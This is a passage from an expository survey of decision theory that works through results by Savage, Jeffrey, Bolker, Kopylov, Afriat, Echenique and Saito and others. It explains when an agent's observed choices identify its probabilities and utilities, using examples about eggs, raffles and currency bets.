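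This also explains why P6 implies de Finetti's and Koopman's less intuitive assumption about equally likely events, which had puzzled Savage. Gaifman and Liu show that the implication depends on the events forming a sigma-algebra. They construct a model with countably many states and events that satisfies P6 and gives the agent a unique probability, even though no event has a probability of exactly 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on.

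Their second theorem requires only two constant acts, one preferred to the other, instead of a constant act for every outcome. It assigns a utility to every outcome that some act gives on an event of positive probability. Between two acts with finitely many outcomes, the agent prefers the one with higher expected utility.

To see how this works, suppose the cook's two constant outcomes are throwing out all the eggs for no payment and throwing them out for $10, with utilities 0 and 1. Both are possible whether or not the sixth egg is good. We now measure the six-egg omelette without asking for it in the rotten state. The cook compares two acts:

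- a six-egg omelette if the egg is good, and no eggs and no payment if it is rotten;
- no eggs and $10 if the egg is good and the coin tosses also produce one of some listed sequences, and no eggs and no payment otherwise.

We adjust the list until he is indifferent. If his chance of the $10 is then 0.48 and his probability for a good egg is 0.8, the omelette's utility is 0.48/0.8 = 0.6. With the two constant outcomes added, the two-state table has 5 × 5 = 25 acts to rank, while Savage would need 8 × 8 = 64. None of the 25 acts gives an outcome in a state where it can't occur.

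The agent must still satisfy Savage's P1 to P6 and rank every act with finitely many outcomes, including all the pasted ones. P6 still requires infinitely many events, though countably many are enough. The agent's preference between the two constant outcomes must also be the same whatever event we condition on. Gaifman and Liu leave open whether the result extends to acts with infinitely many outcomes. They argue that a theory of decision doesn't need such acts, since real choices involve finitely many options and outcomes.

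Abdellaoui and Wakker keep the constant acts and weaken P6 instead, replacing it with two conditions. The first forbids an infinite sequence of equally likely, mutually exclusive events that aren't null. Any agent with a probability satisfies this, because the probabilities of such events would add up to more than 1. The second, solvability, is the richness condition. Suppose the agent prefers act g to act f, but would prefer f if one of its outcomes were replaced with a better one throughout an event B. Then there must be some part of B on which the same replacement makes the agent indifferent between f and g. An agent whose events all have rational probabilities can satisfy both conditions, though it violates Savage's. The set of states can also be finite, but only if the outcomes have just two levels of utility.

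Abdellaoui and Wakker credit Kopylov with first showing, in 2007, that an algebra of events is enough. In fact, his result doesn't require the events to form an algebra. In his example, an urn holds 100 balls, each blue, green, red or yellow. The agent knows that 60 are blue or green and that 60 are blue or yellow. So it knows the probability of "blue or green" (0.6) and of "green or red" (0.4), but the probability of green, the overlap of the two, could be anything from 0 to 0.4. Kopylov calls the collection of events with known probabilities a mosaic. A mosaic may leave out overlaps such as green, but it contains the complement of each of its events and, whenever all the states are divided into events in the mosaic, the union of any two of those events.

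Kopylov proves that if P1 to P6, suitably restated, hold for acts that depend only on events in a mosaic, then the probability on the mosaic is unique and the utility function is unique up to scale. The restated axioms don't restrict preferences involving other acts, so someone with Ellsberg's preferences can have a definite probability for red and for "green or blue" but none for green. The mosaic must still be infinite, which we could arrange by adding coin tosses to the draw from the urn.

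| Result | Events | Constant acts | Acts the agent must rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savage | sigma-algebra with P6 | one for every outcome | all acts |
| Kopylov | mosaic with a restated P6 | one for every outcome | those with finitely many outcomes that depend only on the mosaic |
| Gaifman and Liu | algebra with P6 | two | all with finitely many outcomes |
| Abdellaoui and Wakker | algebra with solvability | one for every outcome | all with finitely many outcomes |

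These papers all assume a complete ranking of pasted acts. This may be the hardest assumption for an observer to work with, because the ranking covers far more acts than anyone could offer.

### Ranking propositions instead of acts

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided the problem of constant acts in *The Logic of Decision* (1965) by not separating states, outcomes and acts at all. In his theory an agent ranks propositions, such as "the egg is good", "I break the egg into the bowl" and "I eat a six-egg omelette". Roughly, it prefers one proposition to another if it would rather learn that the first is true. A proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. So if A and B can't both be true,

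des(A or B) = [p(A) · des(A) + p(B) · des(B)] / [p(A) + p(B)].

So "A or B" can't rank above both A and B, or below both. New propositions come only from "and", "or" and "not", so the agent doesn't have to rank a six-egg omelette made with a rotten egg. If the agent is sure that this can't happen, the ranking leaves the proposition out.

Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, set out the theorem that such numbers exist and a second on how far they are unique. His conditions require that every proposition divide into smaller ones, and that every set of propositions, even an infinite one, have a disjunction, a proposition that is true if any of them is.

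Bolker's test of equal probability also differs from a bet. Suppose an agent ranks two incompatible propositions, A and B, equally and prefers a third, C, which is incompatible with both. If the agent is indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C", then A and B are equally likely, because adding either one as an alternative to C lowers the value by the same amount. Bolker requires the result to be the same for every suitable C.

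This test only compares propositions that the agent ranks equally, and as a result the probabilities are generally not unique. Set the scale so that a proposition certain to be true has desirability 0, and choose a number c. Then replace the probability and desirability of every proposition A with

p′(A) = p(A) · (1 + c · des(A)) and des′(A) = des(A) / (1 + c · des(A)).

As long as 1 + c · des(A) is positive for every A, the new probabilities and desirabilities give the same ranking and obey the same averaging rule. Suppose a good egg and a rotten egg each have probability 0.5, with desirabilities 1 and −1, and that every proposition's desirability is between −1.5 and 1.5. With c = 0.5, the probability of a good egg becomes 0.75, and the desirabilities become 2/3 and −2. With c = −0.5, the probability of a good egg becomes 0.25. So we can't tell, even from the agent's complete ranking of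 propositions, whether it thinks the egg is more likely to be good or rotten.

*Probability is real and value is complex* pictures this freedom geometrically. We draw each proposition as an arrow, with its probability as the horizontal coordinate and its probability times its desirability as the vertical one. The agent prefers propositions with steeper arrows, and tilting all the arrows together preserves their order of steepness, provided none passes the vertical.

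If desirability is unbounded both above and below, c must be 0, because any positive c makes 1 + c · des(A) negative for a bad enough proposition, and any negative c does so for a good enough one. The probability is then unique, and desirability is unique up to scale. If desirability is bounded in even one direction, some nonzero c also works. Bolker, in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, likewise separates a case in which the probability is unique from one in which such transformations are possible. In Savage's theory, by contrast, P7 forces utilities to be bounded in both directions.

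The ambiguity resembles the one between the two cooks. Savage can tell the cooks apart by offering the same dollar on either event. Jeffrey can't use this method because "a dollar and a good egg" and "a dollar and a rotten egg" are different propositions, each with its own desirability, so no prize stays the same across events. The philosopher Richard Bradley showed in 2007 that adding conditional prospects to the ranking, such as "toast if the egg is rotten", makes it possible to recover a unique probability. This restores some of the structure that Jeffrey had removed, though not all of Savage's arbitrary combinations.

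### Agents that think about themselves

Jeffrey's framework also seems to fit better than Savage's when an agent models itself as part of the world. Such an agent may wonder whether it will stick to a plan, or what its own choice would reveal to someone else. Jeffrey's theory lets it assign a probability to "I will break the egg into the bowl", as it can to any other proposition. Savage's states describe only what the agent doesn't control, so his theory gives its current choice no probability. His theory also makes the agent rank acts that it considers impossible, while Jeffrey's leaves them out of the ranking.

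Savage's theory can handle part of this. If the cook worries that he will be distracted, the state can include the distraction, because it is outside his control. His later decisions can be part of the plan he is choosing. Philosophers dispute whether he also needs a probability for the choice he is making now. Isaac Levi argued that such probabilities have no sensible interpretation, while James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz replied that they are meaningful and often necessary for deliberation.

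Savage's separation of acts from states also makes explicit what each act would lead to. In Jeffrey's theory, an act can rank highly because it is a sign of something good that it does nothing to cause. Anyone using his theory therefore needs a further rule for whether such signs should count in a choice.

Savage's theory has another advantage for an observer. An experimenter can offer the cook many bets on the egg, even if most of the acts in the full ranking remain out of reach. But the cook can't choose whether the egg is good, so the experimenter can't offer him a choice that corresponds to his preference between "the egg is good" and "the egg is rotten".

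## What can be learned when states and choices are few?

Nearly all the uniqueness theorems so far need infinitely many events. But most decision problems people write down have only a few states, and an observer can see only finitely many choices. Choices then usually narrow the agent's probabilities and utilities to a range, and in small cases we can calculate its exact width.

### Breakfast by the colour of a card

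Suppose the cook's breakfast depends on a card drawn from a shuffled pack. He likes a restaurant breakfast best (utility 1) and no breakfast least (utility 0). We want to measure the utility u of toast, which is in between. He is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black, so he gives each colour probability 1/2.

With three outcomes and two states there are 3 × 3 = 9 acts. Even if the cook ranks all of them, only one kind of comparison depends on where u lies between 0 and 1. We can offer him a choice between toast whatever the card's color, and a restaurant breakfast if the card is red but nothing if it is black. The first is worth u and the second 1/2, so his choice shows whether u is above or below 1/2.

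If breakfast depends on the suit instead, there are four equally likely states and 3⁴ = 81 acts. An act that gives the restaurant breakfast in b suits and toast in k suits has an expected utility of (b + k·u)/4. It beats an act with b′ and k′, where k′ is smaller than k, exactly when

u > (b′ − b)/(k − k′).

So each comparison tests u against a single fraction with a denominator of at most 4. We can produce all such fractions between 0 and 1 by offering a choice between toast in some suits and the restaurant breakfast in fewer suits, where each option gives nothing in its remaining suits.

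| Toast in | Restaurant breakfast in | u is tested against |
|---|---|---|
| four suits | one, two or three suits | 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 |
| three suits | one or two suits | 1/3, 2/3 |
| two suits | one suit | 1/2 |

The complete ranking of 81 acts therefore places u between two neighbours in the list 0, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 1, unless u equals one of them. A cook with u = 0.35 and a cook with u = 0.49 both fall between 1/3 and 1/2, so they agree on all 3,240 pairs of acts. But if we offered them a choice between toast and a 40% chance of the restaurant breakfast, the first would take the chance and the second would take the toast.

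A pack with a fifth suit would let us tell these two cooks apart, because 2/5 lies between 0.35 and 0.49. If breakfast could depend on the exact card, there would be 52 states and no gap in the list would be wider than 1/52. Savage's P6 implies that the states can be divided as finely as we like, which eliminates the gaps.

A cook whose utility for toast, u, is exactly 1/2 is indifferent in the two-colour problem. We can work out u exactly from his indifference because it gives us an equation, whereas a strict preference would give only an inequality. So a small problem can have a unique answer if the agent is indifferent in enough of the right choices, but we can't assume that he will be.

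### Rankings that no probability fits

The four suits were equally likely, which settled their probabilities. When states are not equally likely, the probabilities can be uncertain too. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal are the only people in a raffle. An agent would rather bet on Ann than on Ben, and on Ben than on Cal, but would rather bet on "Ben or Cal" than on Ann. Ann's probability of winning could then be anything between 1/3 and 1/2. If instead the agent were indifferent between Ben and Cal, and between Ann and "Ben or Cal", the only possible probabilities would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. *Unique subjective probability on finite sets* (1989) studies the probabilities that a finite ranking fixes completely. Few exist when there are few states, but the number grows rapidly as states are added.

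A ranking of events may also fit no probability. De Finetti conjectured that any ranking of finitely many events that satisfied his conditions would match some probability. Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg refuted this in 1959 with a five-state example. *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (van Eijck and Renne, 2014) presents the example as four comparisons.

We can build a ranking of this kind from a raffle with 24 tickets. Ann has 1, Ben 5, Cal 6, Dee 2 and Eve 10. An agent ranks bets on the winner by counting tickets. Four pairs of bets tie, and she slightly prefers one bet in each pair.

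| She prefers to bet on | over | Tickets on each side |
|---|---|---|
| Ann or Ben | Cal | 6 |
| Ann or Cal | Ben or Dee | 7 |
| Ben or Cal | Ann or Eve | 11 |
| Dee or Eve | Ann, Ben or Cal | 12 |

The only other ties come from adding the same people to both sides of one of these pairs, and she breaks those the same way. Her ranking of all 32 events is complete, has no cycles and satisfies de Finetti's other conditions. If the only outcomes are winning a prize and winning nothing, she satisfies all of Savage's postulates except P6.

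Ann, Ben and Cal each appear twice in the four bets in the first column, and Dee and Eve each appear once. The same is true of the second column, so the probabilities of the bets in each column must add up to the same total. But each bet in the first column also has to be more probable than the one beside it, which would make the first total larger, so no assignment of probabilities can meet both requirements.

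Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg also found the condition that rules out such rankings, and the logician Dana Scott later put it into a simpler algebraic form. It applies to any list of comparisons in which each state appears equally often on both sides. If the first event is at least as likely as the second in every comparison, then every comparison must be a tie. This is arguably a requirement of consistency. An agent who held all four bets in the second column might pay a small fee to swap each one for the bet in the first column, and would end up with the same total payout as before, whoever won. But this argument assumes that her preference between two bets doesn't depend on which others she holds. The condition is also much less obvious than de Finetti's, and it has to be checked for lists of every length.

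According to *Simplicial Complexes Obtained from Qualitative Probability Orders* (2011), every ranking on four or fewer states that meets de Finetti's conditions fits some probability. On five states, a ranking can meet the conditions and fit none, but there is always a probability that at worst turns some of its strict preferences into ties, as the ticket counts do here. On six states, some rankings that meet the conditions have no such probability.

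### Many outcomes instead of many states

*Expected Utility in 3D* (Baccelli, 2021) notes that theorems for finitely many states typically require a rich set of outcomes instead. Money is the usual example, because we can adjust a payment by as little as we like.

Suppose there are two states, rain and dry, and we don't know how likely the cook thinks rain is. We find that he is indifferent between the two options in each row:

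| Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|
| $8 if it rains | $4 if it is dry |
| $18 if it rains | $8 if it rains, $4 if it is dry |
| $30 if it rains | $18 if it rains, $4 if it is dry |

In each row, a larger payment if it rains makes up for losing the same $4 if it stays dry. The steps from $0 to $8, from $8 to $18 and from $18 to $30 must therefore be equal in utility, whatever the probability of rain. We can set the utilities of the four amounts at 0, 1, 2 and 3. If he is also indifferent between $8 for certain and $30 if it rains and nothing otherwise, then 1 = 3 · p(rain), so his probability of rain is 1/3. Using a smaller amount than $4 gives a finer scale.

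Peter Wakker turned this kind of measurement into a representation theorem in the 1980s. The theorem assumes a continuum of outcomes, preferences that vary continuously with them, and measured steps that never contradict one another. If at least two states are not null, the agent has exactly one probability distribution over the states and a utility function that is unique up to scale.

*Savage's theorem with a finite number of states* (Gul, 1992) relies on continuity and an analogue of von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. That axiom requires that mixing two options with a third in the same proportions doesn't change which of the two is better. *A Note on Savage's Theorem with a Finite Number of States* (Hens, 1992) assumes smooth preferences and examines the rate at which the agent trades money between states. If the cook has the same amount in both states, he should be willing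 to give up a cent in dry weather for about two cents in rain, because he thinks dry weather is twice as likely. Hens requires this rate to be the same whatever that amount is.

These methods need only two states, but the observer has to find exact points of indifference. Each row of the table above starts from the amount found in the previous row, so an early error affects every later row. The methods also require each outcome to be available in both states, which raises the same problem as constant acts.

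*A Finitistic Axiomatization of Subjective Probability and Utility* avoids infinite sets. It assumes that the outcomes are equally spaced in utility, and measures them with an event of probability 1/2. Equal spacing produces the indifferences that determine the numerical values. The model also requires no choices between a certain outcome and a gamble. But the outcomes people care about are rarely equally spaced.

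### Lotteries with known chances

In 1963 Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann proposed another framework, in which an act assigns a lottery to each state. For example, the agent might get one roulette bet if it rains and a different one if it is dry. The framework gives probabilities for the wheel but not for the weather.

With the wheel, two states are enough to tell the cook with u = 0.35 from the cook with u = 0.49. We measure utilities as Savage did, by finding the chance of a restaurant breakfast that the cook values as much as toast, but the wheel now supplies that chance. We find his probability of rain in the same way, by having him compare a spin for a restaurant breakfast with getting one if it rains. Anscombe and Aumann's proof is much shorter than Savage's because it doesn't have to derive the wheel's chances from bets. *The Role of Subjective Probability and Utility in Decision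 Making* had already shown that a weaker device, a fifty-fifty randomisation between two decisions, removes the need for infinitely many states.

The observer now has to supply a wheel whose stated chances the agent believes. Suppose we tell an agent that a spin gives it a 50% chance of the restaurant breakfast, but it thinks the chance is 40%. If its utility for toast is 0.4, it will be indifferent between toast and the spin, and we will wrongly record that utility as 0.5. We would not make this mistake with Savage's method, because we would measure the agent's own probability for the coin tosses. Anscombe and Aumann also assume that the agent doesn't care whether the wheel is spun before or after the weather is known.

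### What a list of purchases allows

All the methods above let the observer choose the next comparison. Often, though, we have only a list of choices someone has already made. The economist Sydney Afriat studied this problem in 1967 for a consumer who buys bundles of goods at known prices.

Suppose that on occasion k the prices were q_k and the consumer bought bundle x_k. Write q_k·x for what a bundle x would have cost that day. Afriat's theorem states that a utility function under which more is always better fits all the purchases if and only if there are numbers U_k and λ_k, with every λ_k positive, such that for every pair of occasions j and k

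U_j ≤ U_k + λ_k(q_k·x_j − q_k·x_k).

U_k is the utility of the bundle bought on occasion k, and λ_k is roughly what an extra dollar was worth that day. Given such numbers, one function that fits is

u(x) = the smallest, over all k, of U_k + λ_k(q_k·x − q_k·x_k).

On Monday, eggs and rolls cost $1 each, and the cook spends $6 on three of each. On Tuesday, eggs still cost $1 but rolls cost $3, and he spends $7 on four eggs and one roll. He could have had Tuesday's bundle on Monday for $5, so he prefers Monday's. On Tuesday, Monday's bundle would have cost $12. Afriat's inequalities are

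U_Tue ≤ U_Mon − λ_Mon and U_Mon ≤ U_Tue + 5λ_Tue.

We can satisfy them with U_Tue = 0, U_Mon = 1, λ_Mon = 1 and any λ_Tue of at least 0.2. But the choice of λ_Tue matters for bundles he has not bought. If λ_Tue is 0.2, five eggs and two rolls have a utility of 0.8, so he likes them less than Monday's bundle. If λ_Tue is 1, their utility is 2, so he likes them more. Both functions fit everything he did, and they disagree about what he would do next. (If Monday's bundle had cost only $6 on Tuesday, the second inequality would have been U_Mon ≤ U_Tue − λ_Tue, which contradicts the first, and no such function would have fitted.)

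When several utility functions fit the observed choices, an observer can look for the predictions they all share. Caradonna and Chambers (2024), in *Revealed Invariant Preference*, characterise these predictions for a large family of assumptions about preferences. One example is stationarity, which requires that putting the same item in front of two sequences doesn't change which is better. Suppose someone chooses an apple followed by sequence x over a banana followed by sequence y, and also a banana followed by x over an apple followed by y. These choices never compare x with y directly, but they still show which is better. If y were at least as good as x, the choices and stationarity would together imply that an apple followed by x is better than itself, so every stationary preference that fits the choices ranks x above y.

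The prediction depends on both the data and the assumption of stationarity. Suppose we observed two more choices, the same as the first two but with cherries and dragonfruit in place of the apple and banana, and with x and y swapped. Under the same assumption, these would imply that y is better than x. The four choices alone contain no circle, so some preference fits them, but no stationary preference does.

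### Testing for expected utility

Afriat's test checks only whether some utility function fits the observed purchases. In *Savage in the Market*, Echenique and Saito (2015) ask whether a finite list of purchases fits subjective expected utility. Their agent buys state-dependent payments at known prices and is risk-averse, meaning that an extra dollar never becomes worth more to him as he gets richer. The unknowns are one probability for each state and one utility function over money.

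Suppose that on Monday a ticket that pays $1 if it rains costs 40 cents, and a ticket that pays $1 if it is dry costs 20 cents. The cook buys four rain tickets and two dry ones. He pays twice as much for the last rain ticket as for the last dry one, so the rain ticket must be worth twice as much to him. He will have more money if it rains, so an extra dollar is worth no more to him if it rains than if it is dry. He must therefore think rain at least twice as likely as dry weather.

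On Tuesday both kinds of ticket cost 30 cents, and he buys five rain tickets and six dry ones. By the same argument, he must think rain is no more likely than dry weather. If his beliefs and his utility function haven't changed, no probability of rain fits both purchases.

Echenique and Saito generalise this argument to any number of states and purchases. They pair payments from the data so that the first in each pair is larger than the second, and each state and each purchase appears as often among the first payments as among the second. For each pair, they divide the price per dollar of the first payment by that of the second, then multiply the results. The unknown probabilities and the value of an extra dollar at each purchase cancel out, so the product can't exceed 1 for a risk-averse expected-utility maximiser. For the cook, it is (40/20) × (30/30) = 2.

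Conversely, if no such list gives a product above 1, some probability and some risk-averse utility function fit all the purchases. An efficient algorithm can check this condition, although the number of possible lists is unlimited. The test covers only one good, money, and doesn't apply to agents who like risk.

Choices that pass the test still fit a range of probabilities and utility functions. Suppose Tuesday's prices had been 60 cents for rain and 20 cents for dry weather, and the cook had bought the same tickets. Then Monday's purchase would show that he thinks rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather, and Tuesday's that he thinks it is at most three times as likely. Any probability of rain from 2/3 to 3/4 would fit his choices if paired with a suitable utility function.

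Real people often fail tests of this kind. Echenique, Imai and Saito ran them on experimental subjects in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*. Most subjects' choices fitted some utility function. They also responded to price changes in the direction that subjective expected utility predicts, but too weakly to be consistent with the theory. For such a subject, there is no correct pair of probability and utility function to identify, even though an Afriat-style function fits the choices.

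### Does more data help?

*Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2021) gives conditions under which the range of preferences that fit the observed choices shrinks to a single one as the number of choices grows. An experimenter, Alice, offers a subject, Bob, one pair of options after another. After each choice, she looks for a preference that fits all his choices so far.

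The first condition is that the options Alice uses come arbitrarily close to every possible option, and that she eventually asks about every pair of options she uses. The second is that Bob's preference is locally strict, meaning that whenever he finds x at least as good as y, there are options arbitrarily close to x and y between which he has a strict preference. Without this second condition, Bob could be indifferent across a whole region. Because Alice sees only which option he picks, total indifference would be consistent with any choices he made.

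These two conditions ensure that any two different preferences will eventually lead to different choices, so an infinite record would identify Bob's preference. But Alice's estimate can still be wrong after any finite number of choices. Suppose the options are numbers from 0 to 1, Bob prefers larger numbers, and Alice never offers exactly 0. She could always fit a utility function that starts at 1 for the number 0, drops to 0 just below the smallest number she has offered, and then rises back to 1. This function explains every choice Bob has made, but it treats his worst option as one of his best. As the data grow, the drop gets steeper and moves closer to the number 0, but the function still gives that number a utility of 1.

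Chambers and colleagues exclude this with a third condition, that the class of preferences Alice considers is closed, meaning that if a sequence of preferences in the class approaches a limit, the limit is also in the class. The class of all locally strict preferences is not closed, because the functions with the plunge approach a preference that ranks 0 at least as high as everything else, which is not locally strict. Under all three conditions, and a technical one on the set of options, any sequence of preferences that fits the growing data converges to the same limit, which is Bob's preference if he has one in the class.

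Expected-utility preferences over lotteries with a fixed, finite set of prizes form a closed class if we exclude indifference between all lotteries. So Alice can recover Bob's utilities, up to scale, to any precision she likes. A small region of lotteries is enough if the chances of all the prizes vary within it. As before, the chances must be known, and Alice has to assume from the start that Bob maximises expected utility over the whole range of lotteries.

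The result also holds when Bob sometimes makes mistakes. If Alice draws the pairs at random and Bob is more likely than not to pick the option he prefers, she can estimate his preference by choosing the one in the class that contradicts the fewest of his choices. Her estimate still converges to his true preference, as long as she almost never draws a pair between which he is indifferent. For expected-utility preferences, Chambers and colleagues also give a bound on how many choices are enough for a given precision, and this bound rises steeply with the number of prizes.

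## Do choices separate what an agent believes from what it wants?

Even if an observer has the cook's complete ranking of acts, over as many states as Savage's theorem requires, the theorem gives a unique answer only among representations in which an outcome has the same utility in every state. If we also allow state-dependent utility, which varies with the state in which the cook receives an outcome, nearly any probability fits the same ranking.

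### Trading probability against utility

An expected utility is a sum of products, one for each state. If we halve a state's probability and double the utility of everything the cook could receive there, that state's product stays the same. More generally, let p and u represent the cook's ranking, and take any other probability q that is positive in every state. Define a new utility v, which depends on the state s as well as the outcome x:

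v(s, x) = [p(s)/q(s)] · u(x).

When we calculate an expected utility with q and v, the q's cancel:

Σ q(s) · v(s, f(s)) = Σ q(s) · [p(s)/q(s)] · u(f(s)) = Σ p(s) · u(f(s)).

Every act f has the same expected utility as before, so the cook makes the same choices. (If there are infinitely many states, we can divide them into finitely many events and use one factor throughout each event.)

In the omelette problem, the cook gave the egg a 0.8 probability of being good. To lower this to 0.5, we multiply the utilities in the "good" column by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and those in the "rotten" column by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

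| Act | Utilities if good and if rotten, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 | Utilities if good and if rotten, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5 | Expected utility either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | 10 and 0 | 16 and 0 | 8.0 |
| Break into saucer | 9 and 7 | 14.4 and 2.8 | 8.6 |
| Throw away | 6 and 8 | 9.6 and 3.2 | 6.4 |

Comparing bets on the egg with bets on coin tosses reveals the cook's probability only if a dollar is worth the same to him whether or not the egg is good. Suppose he thinks the egg is 50% likely to be good, but a dollar is worth 1.6 to him if it is good and 0.4 if it is rotten. A bet that pays a dollar if the egg is good is then worth 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8. A bet that pays a dollar on toss sequences with a total probability of r is worth r × (0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = r, because he may win it whether the egg is good or rotten. He is indifferent between the two bets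 when r is 0.8, so we record his probability as 0.8 instead of 0.5.

Baccelli points out that we could even give all agents who satisfy Savage's postulates the same probabilities, for example equal ones for every state, and explain all the differences in their behavior by their utilities.

### Why P3 and P4 don't help

P3 and P4 don't prevent this. P3 requires the cook to rank outcomes the same way whatever event he learns has occurred, but multiplying all the utilities in a state by the same positive number doesn't change their order. P4 requires that the prize not affect which event he prefers to bet on. If a good egg makes both a dollar and a penny four times as valuable to him, switching the prize from one to the other doesn't change his bet.

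The two postulates do exclude less regular kinds of state-dependence. Suppose the cook thinks the egg is 30% likely to be good, and that a dollar is worth four times as much to him if the egg is good than if it is rotten, but a thousand dollars is worth only twice as much. For a dollar he would bet on the egg being good, since 0.3 × 4 is greater than 0.7. For a thousand he would bet on it being rotten, since 0.3 × 2 is less than 0.7. This switch violates P4, and no state-independent utility function represents his choices.

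Stricter postulates of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem, because they would constrain only the ranking of acts, which the reweighting doesn't change. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, thinks that people have confused state-independent preferences with state-independent utilities. Postulates like P3 and P4 express state-independent preferences. They guarantee that some representation with state-independent utilities exists, but not that it is the right one.

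### Dollars and yen

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane illustrated the problem in 1990 with a currency example, which also works with two states. A dollar buys 100 yen in the first state and 200 yen in the second. The agent's utility is proportional to the money he receives, and he is indifferent between winning a dollar in the first state and winning one in the second.

An observer in New York treats a dollar as the same outcome in both states and concludes that the agent gives each state a probability of 1/2. An observer in Tokyo offers bets of 100 yen. In the first state 100 yen are worth a dollar, but in the second they are worth 50 cents, so the agent values the bet on the first state twice as highly. If the Tokyo observer treats 100 yen as the same outcome in both states, he concludes that the agent's probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3.

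Both observers have applied Savage's method correctly, and they predict the same choice between any two bets in either currency. In the Tokyo observer's representation, a dollar has twice as much utility in the second state, which is the reweighting again, with factors of 3/4 and 3/2. The agent's bets can't show which currency keeps its value across the states, and perhaps neither does. (Savage found that probabilities can shift in a related way when we simplify a decision problem, in what he called a pseudo-microcosm.)

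This agreement about choices depends on the agent maximising expected utility. Schervish, Kadane and Seidenfeld also consider minimax, the rule of choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss. In their example, option A loses 0.5 in the first state and 2 in the second, while option B loses 1 in both, so minimax selects B. They then convert the losses into a second currency, one unit of which is worth 0.5 units of the first currency in the first state and 2 in the second. In the second currency, A loses 1 in both states, while B loses 2 in the first and 0.5 in the second, so minimax selects A.

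### A letter to Savage

Aumann (1987) raised the problem with Savage in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, which was published sixteen years later as an appendix to an essay by Jacques Drèze. In an example Tsakas adapts from this correspondence, a man is paralysed by a neurological disease and may or may not recover within a year. His wife loves him, and extra money would mean more to her if he recovered and they could spend it together.

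Suppose she is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays out $100,000 if he stays paralysed. By buying it, she loses $10,000 if he recovers and gains $90,000 if he doesn't. Her indifference is consistent with different beliefs about his recovery, depending on how much a dollar is worth to her in each state. If it is worth the same in both, she must think he is 90% likely to recover. If it is worth nine times as much when he recovers, she must think his chance of recovery is 50%, and if it is worth 81 times as much, 10%.

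Savage might have treated money with a healthy husband and money with a paralysed one as different outcomes, as he did with the tennis racket at the picnic. But then no outcome could occur in both states, so the constant acts his proof needs, which give the same outcome in every state, would be impossible. In his reply to Aumann, he accepted that the problem was serious but was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

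### What her choices still show

Within a single state, the reweighting multiplies every utility by the same positive number, so it preserves the order of the outcomes and the ratios between differences in utility. If the egg is good, the step in utility from throwing it away to using the saucer is three times the step from the saucer to the bowl, under both the original utilities (3 and 1) and the reweighted ones (4.8 and 1.6). The agent's aversion to risk within each state also stays the same.

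Baccelli concludes that choices essentially identify an agent's desires but not its beliefs, which is surprising because people often use the theory to measure beliefs. The conclusion depends on what we count as a desire. Whether a dollar matters more to the wife if her husband recovers is arguably a question about what she wants, and her choices leave it as open as the question of how likely she thinks he is to recover. Baccelli replies that most decision theorists don't need such comparisons when they measure utility for its own sake.

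Choices also leave an agent's desires undetermined in null states, where the agent is indifferent to what it receives. Savage gives these states a probability of zero, but the agent may consider them possible and not care what it gets there. A voter who doesn't care about money if her candidate wins would bet every dollar on the candidate losing, even if she expected a win. Savage's method would then assign the win a probability of zero. So choices don't even identify which states an agent considers possible. The alternative probability q must be positive wherever Savage's p is, but it can be positive in null states too.

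### Beliefs that depend on the act

Different beliefs can produce the same choices in ways other than state-dependence. Building on 2017 work by David Dillenberger and co-authors, Baccelli describes a second family of representations, in which both the probabilities and the utility function may change with the act the agent is considering.

Suppose an agent's utility is proportional to money and she thinks rain is 25% likely. She finds a ticket that pays $100 if it rains as good as $25 for certain, and a ticket that pays $100 if it stays dry as good as $75. Now suppose her utility is the square root of money, which makes her averse to risk. She could still value the tickets at $25 and $75 if her beliefs depended on which ticket she held. When she holds the rain ticket, she thinks rain is 50% likely, so the ticket's expected utility is 0.5 × √100 = 5, the utility of $25. When she holds the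 dry ticket, she thinks dry weather is about 87% likely, so its expected utility is about 8.7, the utility of $75.

Suppose one agent is neutral about risk and has fixed beliefs, while another is averse to risk and optimistic about whatever ticket she holds. If the second agent's optimism exactly offsets her risk aversion for every act, both agents assign the same value to each act and so always make the same choices.

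In Baccelli's three-state example, each act has its own utility function and its own probabilities. Act f yields 49, 25 and 1 in the three states, and act g yields 2, 2 and 32.

| Act | Utility of x | Probabilities | Equally good certain amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | x | 1/5, 3/5, 1/5 | 25 |
| f | √x | 12/35, 17/35, 6/35 | 25 |
| g | x | 1/5, 3/5, 1/5 | 8 |
| g | log₂ x | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 8 |

We have to compare these acts by the certain amounts, because expected square roots and expected logarithms are on different scales.

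Besides optimism, such an agent may have real influence over the outcome. Economists call this moral hazard. For example, a manager can make high profits more likely by working harder. Her probabilities and utilities both depend on the contract she signs, because it affects how hard she works and effort is unpleasant. If the two effects exactly cancel out, her choices satisfy all of Savage's postulates. This may be rare in practice, but because it is possible, an observer who allows for act-dependence can't even recover the agent's attitude to risk, which the reweighting had left intact.

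### Letting the agent influence the states

Researchers have proposed several ways to identify beliefs without assuming that utility is the same in every state, all of which add something to the ranking of acts. In 1983, Edi Karni and co-authors suggested including hypothetical preferences, such as what the wife would choose if the chance of recovery were 50%. Her answers would show how much a dollar is worth to her in each state, and we could then work out her actual probability from her actual choices. But nobody can put her in the hypothetical situation, so we would have to rely on what she says she would choose. Karni later designed a mechanism that approximates beliefs by making the monetary stakes larger and larger. It requires bounded utilities and, as he acknowledged, payments that are either enormous or hypothetical.

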